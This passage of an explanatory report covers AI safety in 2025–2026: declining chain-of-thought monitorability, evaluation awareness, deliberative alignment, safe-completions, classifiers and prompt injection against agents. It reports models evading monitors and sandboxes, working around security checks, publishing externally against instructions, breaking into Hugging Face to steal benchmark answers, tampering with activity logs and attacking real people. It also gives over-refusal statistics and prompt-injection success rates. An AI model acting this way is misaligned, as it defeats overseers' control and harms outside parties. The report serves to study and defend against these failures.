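Six months later, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length, reported lower monitorability than for earlier models on the company's standard tests. OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in conditions that gave the model an incentive to avoid detection. The Stack reports that Astra's chains of thought were often shorter and left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitoring, the model could also adjust its reasoning in ways that made detection less likely.

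The news alarmed people inside the company too. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author and by then a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also signed the paper. OpenAI followed the paper's recommendation to measure monitorability and publish the results. It still released Astra, but the paper had never advised companies against releasing such a model.

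#### Why better pretraining makes monitoring harder

The argument that hard tasks require written reasoning depends on what counts as hard. Researchers measure this by finding the longest task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and the cutoff is usually the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Astra was a large jump on this measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its limit is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The plausible range is wider, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test collection. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would probably pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the estimate is right, Astra was more than three years ahead of that forecast.

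OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, appeared on 10 November and examined the causes. The researchers looked at two things that should make a model harder to monitor, and found that different parts of development affect them:

- Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could solve more without written reasoning, as could models with certain changes in architecture.
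- Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make a model better at controlling its chain of thought.

Wang and colleagues call both of these imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This is a more serious problem than the one Baker and colleagues found, because a company loses relatively little by choosing not to train against its monitor, but it can't avoid lowering perplexity without giving up the main purpose of pretraining.

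The result also changes how to read OpenAI's earlier findings. In 2025, the company found no meaningful harm to monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scales it then used, but its perplexity scores were in a long flat stretch at the time. Monitorability may therefore have stayed stable more because of slow progress in pretraining than because of anything the developers did to preserve it.

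Architecture may have contributed to Astra's jump. draganover cites reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Such a model can do more computation for each word of visible reasoning. If the reports are accurate, this is close to the kind of design decision that, according to the position paper, companies should weigh against monitorability. draganover wants every leading company to publish, as OpenAI has done, how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without writing out their reasoning. This would help show how much of a decline comes from pretraining and how much from architecture.

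#### The UK institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute had expected some of this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in the tests it runs on models before release. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

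An accompanying post, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), summarises the findings for general readers, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing out its working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

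Another experiment shows how much monitoring depends on seeing a model's reasoning. The institute told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs, and a newer model, which the institute identifies only by the codename DERWENT, did so in 32%.

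The institute's 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Counting every run, the model got out undetected in about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). The 16% is better for estimating how this model behaves when someone gives it such an instruction. The 45% matters more to a safety team deciding whether to rely on an action-only monitor, because it better reflects what the monitor can catch once a model is trying. The monitor did catch almost every case in which the model needed the most complicated actions to get out.

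凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. It also describes cases where OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity. In those cases the reasoning stayed transparent, and METR found no evidence that a model had successfully tampered with the reasoning. So in late 2026 the chain of thought still exposed real misbehaviour, even in the models that had become harder to monitor.

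The institute also considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. Models can do a growing amount of work without writing out their reasoning, so monitors will probably be able to reliably catch a narrower range of misbehaviour.

#### Attempts to restore it

Developers might be able to train monitorability back in. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which here is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward is high when the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The method uses no monitor, so the model isn't trained against a monitor's verdicts.

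They tried it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, and it helped with all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without this modification. The results are promising but come from models built for experiments, and a model as capable as Astra may respond differently. The method also puts direct training pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has tried to avoid since o1. A developer would need to check that the model had become more open and had not merely learned to write reasoning that predicts its answers but omits its motives.

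In the meantime, better reporting would at least show which part of the process is failing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. When several indicators get worse at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. This helps developers choose a remedy. They can replace a weak monitor, but a better one won't help much if the model never wrote the evidence down.

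### Models that suspect a test

Developers have also learned from reading the reasoning that their models often suspect they are being tested. Because of this evaluation awareness, a good test result may be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

In one set of tests before release, the UK institute found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when it tells them a monitor is watching.

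In the worst case, a figure like 96% could make a clean test result much weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. But suppose the model suspects a test in 960 of those runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the same rule limits the rate of misbehaviour in that situation only to below about 3 in 40, or 7.5%, which is 25 times higher.

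The real loss is probably smaller, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. And if the model is just as suspicious in real use, the tests may still be representative. The important measure is how much its behaviour changes when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls the desirable property evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves consistently whether or not it believes someone is testing it. Anthropic asks for this in the document that sets out Claude's intended character.

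Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had influenced a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

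The 43% is arguably more worrying than the 96%, because it counts only cases in which the suspicion seems to have changed the model's behaviour. It also doesn't depend on the model writing the suspicion down, which is an advantage now that models write less. But cheema fairly objects that Anthropic's card barely indicates how the behaviour changed, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might act more cautiously and look better in the audit than it is, or it might play along with a scenario it considers fictional and look worse than it is. Readers of the card can't tell which effect is larger.

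An incident at the UK institute showed that both effects matter. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

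A monitor that read this reasoning would have found an apparently innocent explanation for the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Developers therefore have reason to discount good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested, but much less reason to excuse bad behaviour, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

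## How safeguards were rebuilt for models that reason and act

Once developers could no longer rule out that a model had dangerous abilities, their case for releasing it depended on its safeguards. They have since rebuilt those safeguards. Reasoning gave them a better way to teach a model its rules, while agents exposed users to attacks that the old safeguards did little to stop.

### Teaching a model the text of the rules

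Older safety training showed a model many examples of good and bad answers and left it to work out the rules behind them. The model also had to answer immediately, however unclear the case. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), published that December, describes the method behind o1 and its successors, which teaches a reasoning model the rules themselves:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
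2. It puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, gives the model requests that raise safety issues, and collects the model's reasoning and answers. Another model that can see the rules filters out the bad ones.
3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules and apply them unprompted.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with rewards from a model that has access to the rules.

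In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how an adult website can take payments that the police can't trace. o1 decodes the message in its chain of thought, identifies the attempt to trick it, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) allows a more informative comparison because GPT-4.5 was the company's largest model yet but did not reason at length before answering.

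| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the strongest jailbreaks in StrongReject | 37% | 34% | 87% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks written by people | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Safe answers to attacks developed against o3-mini | 50% | 51% | 63% |
| Safe answers to requests for risky advice | 40% | 46% | 68% |
| Harmless requests answered, standard set | 71% | 71% | 79% |

More pre-training barely improved GPT-4.5's resistance to jailbreaks, while o1 did much better on most of the tests. But the models differ in more than their safety training, so the table can't show how much of o1's lead came from learning the rules and how much from having time to think.

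The attacks in the third row came from red-teamers working against o3-mini, another reasoning model. o3-mini gave safe answers to only 26% of them, about half GPT-4o's rate. OpenAI expected this because the attacks were aimed at o3-mini. The result still supports a warning in Mowshowitz's *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's original tests had been designed for models that don't reason about rules, and that attackers would come up with new ones for models that do.

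Mowshowitz thought the method worked well for enforcing a content policy but would be frightening as a company's main approach to alignment. A model that doesn't share its developer's aims could reason just as carefully about how to satisfy the letter of a rule. A reader of the post pointed out that a rule against causing some outcome doesn't specify what a model should do about an action with a 2% chance of causing it. This problem matters more for agents than for chatbots.

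### Partial answers in place of flat refusals

o1 and o3 still made an all-or-nothing choice between complying and refusing, and they based it largely on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how easily this went wrong. They asked o3 two questions about the electrical set-up for igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although both asked for the same information.

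OpenAI's replacement, which it first used in GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question is perfectly helpful but seriously unsafe (h = 1, s = 0), so it earns no reward. A flat refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might earn 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles, leaves out the operational details and suggests a legitimate source of help might earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the most useful answer that the rules allow. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

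Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer, which is consistent with OpenAI's rule against grading the chain of thought. The earlier imitation stage, however, shapes the reasoning directly, because the model learns to copy reasoning that cites the rules. This difference between the stages largely explains the tension in the o1 announcement between not grading the chain of thought and teaching the model to reason about policy.

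To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the new version was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, then compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

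Measured helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score by definition, so this figure overstates the improvement, and the human comparison is better evidence.

The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in many other ways. In the controlled pair, the new version did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. The reward formula could produce such failures because a complete answer with a small violation (h = 1, s = 0.7) earns 0.7, more than the fully safe partial answer above.

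*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work by other researchers on safe answers that give explanations and suggest alternatives, though its own method keeps the refusal and makes it more constructive.

### Classifiers, bans and vetted access

Models that might help someone make a biological weapon needed safeguards beyond training. For GPT-5, OpenAI added a two-stage automated check that scans all traffic to the reasoning models, including users' messages, calls to outside tools, and final answers. A fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model classifies the answer. Users may see general science, but not help with weapons or high-risk laboratory work.

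OpenAI published figures for each layer. gpt-5-thinking gave acceptable answers to 92.1% of a set of difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates, compared with 82.9% for o3. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology conversations. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. If the layers failed independently, the share of difficult prompts that produced a dangerous answer and got it past both checks would be roughly:

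(1 − 0.921) × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 1.5%

A skilled attacker looks for a prompt that defeats every layer at once, so the layers won't fail independently. The UK AI Security Institute found one such jailbreak, which OpenAI was patching when it published the card. The institute's testers knew details of the safeguards that an ordinary attacker wouldn't. OpenAI also argued that anyone developing the attack on its live service would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account.

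That argument shows how much OpenAI relies on enforcement against accounts. OpenAI uses automated systems and human specialists to find people who repeatedly seek help with biological weapons. It bans them, watches for them returning under other accounts, and in extreme cases may notify the police. This is harder when a customer has built its own service on the model, because OpenAI sees only the customer's account. OpenAI introduced an identifier that customers can attach to each of their users, so it can block one person without cutting off the whole service.

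A security engineer testing a hospital's network may need the same information as a criminal, and developers can't reliably tell the two apart from the text of a request. Developers have responded by checking who is asking. With GPT-5, OpenAI announced a programme for vetted life scientists, who would get detailed answers to dual-use questions but still no help with weapons. OpenAI's later Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted defenders fewer interruptions, but still forbids them to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission.

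There is disagreement about how many people should have this access. According to TechInformed, OpenAI published a plan in April 2026 that argued for tiers of access that would reach government bodies and smaller operators of critical infrastructure, instead of a small group of approved organisations. The next month, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a specialised security model in limited preview.

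Wider access would help defenders who could never get onto a short list of approved users, such as small water companies, which probably need the help more than large banks. It would also create more accounts for criminals to steal or obtain by deception. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that its system's safety would depend partly on the security of the users it vetted. Broad access therefore makes most sense for finding and fixing flaws, with much tighter limits on building working attacks.

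### Agents and instructions from strangers

Checks on users do little to prevent prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to be the user. For example, a shop's web page might contain instructions for a shopping agent to order three pairs of trainers when the user asked for one.

#### Anthropic's computer use, October 2024

Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by reading screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It completed only 14.9% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, while people complete about 72%. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* argues that this limited ability was a reason to release the model early, so that the company could start on the safety problems before models became more dangerous.

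That announcement says that screenshots could contain malicious instructions, but Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* defines prompt injection as an attack by "a malicious user", much as one would for a chatbot. Anthropic built test sets of injection attacks and trained the model on adversarial examples, but the addendum gives no success rate for the attacks. It advises customers to run the model on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and the internet, and have a person supervise sensitive tasks.

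Anthropic focused on misuse. It built classifiers to detect abuse and, with the US elections approaching, monitored requests for election-related activity. It also steered the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

#### Operator, January 2025

OpenAI published much more about Operator, a product that used a web browser on a person's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (2025) divides the risks by whether the harmful intention or error comes from the user, the model or the website.

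To see how often the model made mistakes, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder on the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the model to ask the user before it took an action with outside consequences, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In tests on 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

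OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is nearly as high as the share of risky actions for which the model asked for confirmation, so the estimate seems to depend on users noticing almost every error they are shown. People who approve dozens of routine requests probably miss more errors than that.

Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions outright, rather than ask the user to confirm them, and it did so in 94% of test cases. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

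OpenAI tested prompt injection on 31 scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model. The attacks succeeded in 62% of cases with no defences, 47% when OpenAI only added warnings to the prompt, and 23% against the final model. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered one of them truly concerning. A separate monitor, which scans the screen and pauses the agent when it detects a suspected injection, caught that one. On 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions, the monitor missed only one, a borderline case.

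After one of those sessions, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. This shows how quickly the company can respond to a known attack, but it also suggests that the 99% figure describes attacks much like those it had already studied. The monitor's success rate against a new kind of attack may be closer to 79%. The software developer Simon Willison was sceptical at the launch and expected many new attacks to succeed. He advised people to start a fresh session for each task so that the agent wouldn't still be logged in to their other accounts.

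#### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI also treated as highly capable in biology, combined Operator's browser with a terminal and access to users' files and email. An attacker who took control of it could therefore do more damage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares how often the new model and two versions of Operator resisted attacks in the visual browser:

| Attack | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
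|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Getting the agent to fetch private data and send it out | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The new agent was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring stray instructions but worse at protecting data. The most serious attacks still succeeded a third of the time. These tests covered only the model, not the product's other defences.

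OpenAI therefore also limited the damage a successful attack could do. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so an attacker couldn't extract what the product remembered about a user. It restricted the terminal to downloading images and certain datasets. For GPT-5 the following month, OpenAI restricted the model to stored copies of web pages after it had read from a user's connected accounts, so a hijacked model couldn't send private data out by requesting a live page. These limits work even when an attack deceives the model, so they protect against new kinds of attack more dependably than training does.

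### What a low success rate leaves out

Newer models resist prompt injection much better, at least in their developers' own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results that OpenAI published in August 2026. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI generated these attacks with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Indirect attacks, which arrive through web pages, emails or files, succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

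An average like this describes a typical attack, and no limit on the number of attempts accompanies it. An attacker can keep going. If each attempt against Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0377)²⁰ ≈ 54%

With 100 attempts it would be about 98%. As with capability tests, real attempts aren't fully independent, but that doesn't help the defender much. An attacker can open an ordinary account, test attacks on an agent there until one works reliably, and only then put it on a public page where the victim's agent will encounter it.

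Attackers can also reach many people at once, and one who doesn't care whose passwords they steal needs only a small share of attacks to work. If 10,000 agents each read a page with an average attack on it, about 377 will follow the attacker's instructions, whether or not the attempts are independent.

A low jailbreak success rate can mean little, because an attacker needs just one method that works. In a contest to jailbreak GPT-5's safeguards, participants on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks (0.98%). OpenAI sorted the successes into only six types.

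OpenAI had two answers to this for jailbreaks. Its output monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 examples OpenAI reviewed, and OpenAI judged the other two not to be harmful. The safeguards also stopped participants about once every four messages, and a real user who triggered them that often would risk a ban. The threat of a ban is much weaker against prompt injection, because the account carrying out the attack belongs to the victim. An attacker who gets banned while practising loses only the practice account. Injection success rates would be far more useful if developers reported them after one, ten and a hundred attempts by an adaptive attacker.

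### False alarms and interruptions

Stronger safeguards also block some harmless requests. OpenAI tuned Operator to be especially cautious, and it complied with only 55% of harmless requests on a standard set of tests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. In GPT-5's biology checks, about 35% of the content that the reasoning monitor flagged in a difficult test set was acceptable. OpenAI says it chose to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block safe ones.

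Even a very accurate monitor can often interrupt long tasks. Operator's injection monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If the errors are spread evenly, a task that takes 50 screens has about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. Real attacks are presumably rare in normal browsing. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one, and users might learn to dismiss all the alarms.

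A more basic limitation of confirmations and watch mode is that they need a person at the screen. That was reasonable for a product that ordered groceries in a few minutes, but when someone leaves an agent to work overnight, either the agent waits for hours or the user approves everything in advance. By March 2026, OpenAI was also measuring how often GPT-5.4 Thinking asked for confirmations it didn't need. Restrictions on what an agent can reach don't depend on anyone's attention, so developers will probably have to rely on them more as tasks get longer.

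### Products built on someone else's model

The ChatGPT agent system card describes a complete product. Many agents, however, are made by companies that rent another developer's model and build their own software around it. A system card for the model alone doesn't show whether these agents are safe, because it doesn't cover the tools the companies connect, the permissions they grant or the warnings they leave out.

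When OpenAI offered Operator's underlying model to developers in March 2025, it warned that they could change the system's instructions, which makes jailbreaks easier, and could run the model outside a browser, where a successful prompt injection could do more harm. OpenAI also recommended human oversight because the model completed only 38.1% of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark. It shared its prompt injection checks and provided an isolated environment as a starting point, but developers were responsible for using that environment properly and reviewing what the model did.

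The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of released agents, shows how documentation can differ between agents. Its entry for *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, which covers computer use, cites Anthropic's model card addendum as the developer's safety evaluation. The entry lists no customer restrictions, and under monitoring and shutdown it lists only the advice to use a virtual machine. The entry for ChatGPT agent describes product features, including a pause button, a visible record of actions, required approvals, and a digital signature on every web request that lets sites recognise the agent.

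Model developers can't test thousands of products they have never seen, but they can publish results for the model on its own, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent. Another company needs those results because it may not have OpenAI's other defences. The company that builds a product then has to test it with the product's own tools and permissions, because nobody else can.

This division of responsibility matters more now that customers can change the safeguards. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI stopped training a single confirmation policy into the model. The model instead follows OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that each developer can write. Two shopping agents built on the same model may therefore stop to ask the user at different points, and OpenAI can't report in its card how well either developer's policy works.

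## How safety rules reached training and internal use

Classifiers, bans and confirmations protect people after a product is released, but an agent can do damage earlier. It uses tools during training, testers ask it to attempt dangerous tasks, and the developer's staff give it real work before customers can. In 2026, models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and OpenAI twice paused training for safety reasons.

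### Why release was too late for the main check

METR found that the first three scaling policies already planned tests during training, as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. But their strictest requirements applied to few models. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High level must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a Critical model must also have them during development. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which deals with the company's legal duties, applies mainly to released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model evades oversight.

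An agent can do harm even without a malicious user. For example, it may break into a system because doing so would help it finish a task.

OpenAI now argues that research needs tighter controls than public use, for three reasons reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Models in research have not finished their safety training or reviews. Researchers sometimes run much larger set-ups than the public gets, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves a huge number of actions that no person checks individually.

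### The long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and a limited group of staff could use it under monitoring.

One failure came during the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The contest's instructions were to publish on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox was meant to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a way out and published its entry. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

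OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The upload seems to have done no harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it, even though only its own staff had access to the model.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check stopped it, it worked around the check and stated this in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. Anyone reading the whole session could have seen the plan, but the approval system judged each action separately.

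OpenAI paused access and rebuilt the safeguards:

1. It turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions, which its models did less well in long sessions.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.
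4. It gave users better ways to inspect a session and see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is debatable because, although the consequences were minor, severity should also depend on what would have happened if the actions had worked. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it did any damage. In another, the model tried without good reason to access computing resources that belonged to other employees.

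OpenAI described the episode publicly on 20 July, several weeks after it had restored limited access for staff. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in those weeks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That reassurance covered staff use of the long-running model but not testing, where a much more serious incident had already happened. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research systems, as well as systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI began treating this as a security incident on 5 July, the day after an internal service that the models had been using went down. The outage therefore seems to have drawn attention to the breach before any monitor did.

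OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, they broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

The incident exposed a conflict between testing a model well and testing it safely. Once testers remove a model's refusals and filters, the only safeguards left are isolation and monitoring, which the model may be unusually good at defeating.

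The main model involved was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never planned to release it, so a review before release would not have covered it. The Preparedness Framework's rules for development wouldn't have helped much either, because they apply to Critical models, and OpenAI only determined on 7 August that it might have such a model.

OpenAI responded by stopping research use of its leading models wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other work item by item. Some projects resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

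OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Platformer reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on the case over six days in July and August. They published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page post-mortem, Fortune (2026) reported on 26 August. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not legally required to publish so much detail.

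Before that report appeared, METR had asked for a more regular process in which AI companies would log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, looking for the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do or at least review this work. An outage or a breach is fairly easy to describe, but unless a company knows why its model attacked someone, it can't be sure that closing one gap will prevent the next attack.

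### The August pause and the cost of monitoring

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them against attacks and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

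Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any aspect of AI development because of safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had made the work more urgent. The pause also partly followed existing policy. OpenAI had to consider Astra, and its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development when a model reached the Critical level.

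In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, staff use and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and neither category includes cybersecurity tests.

For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. It monitors all of Astra's tool use. Automated detectors run continuously and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under these rules, a model could keep running for up to an hour after the system flagged it, which is as long as the long-running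 model took to get out of its sandbox.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring costs roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between tasks. If a model uses 100 units of compute, the monitors use another 20. A company with a fixed supply of chips that monitored all its inference would therefore get about 17% less work from its models:

1 − 100/120 ≈ 17%

This is a lot of computing power for a company that is always short of chips, and OpenAI also reported delays and extra engineering work. These demands give developers a reason to monitor only the riskiest work, but to do that they have to know in advance where the risk is. OpenAI's selection had left out some of the runs in which models used tools.

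### The September pause

The new arrangements failed in a smaller way on 20 September. An agent training on a search task was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot.

日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after about two and a half hours. That is five times the half-hour that OpenAI's August rules allowed for ruling out a false alarm. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which presumably explains some of the delay.

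OpenAI stopped that run. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and had itself attacked the system again. The pause lasted until 1 October.

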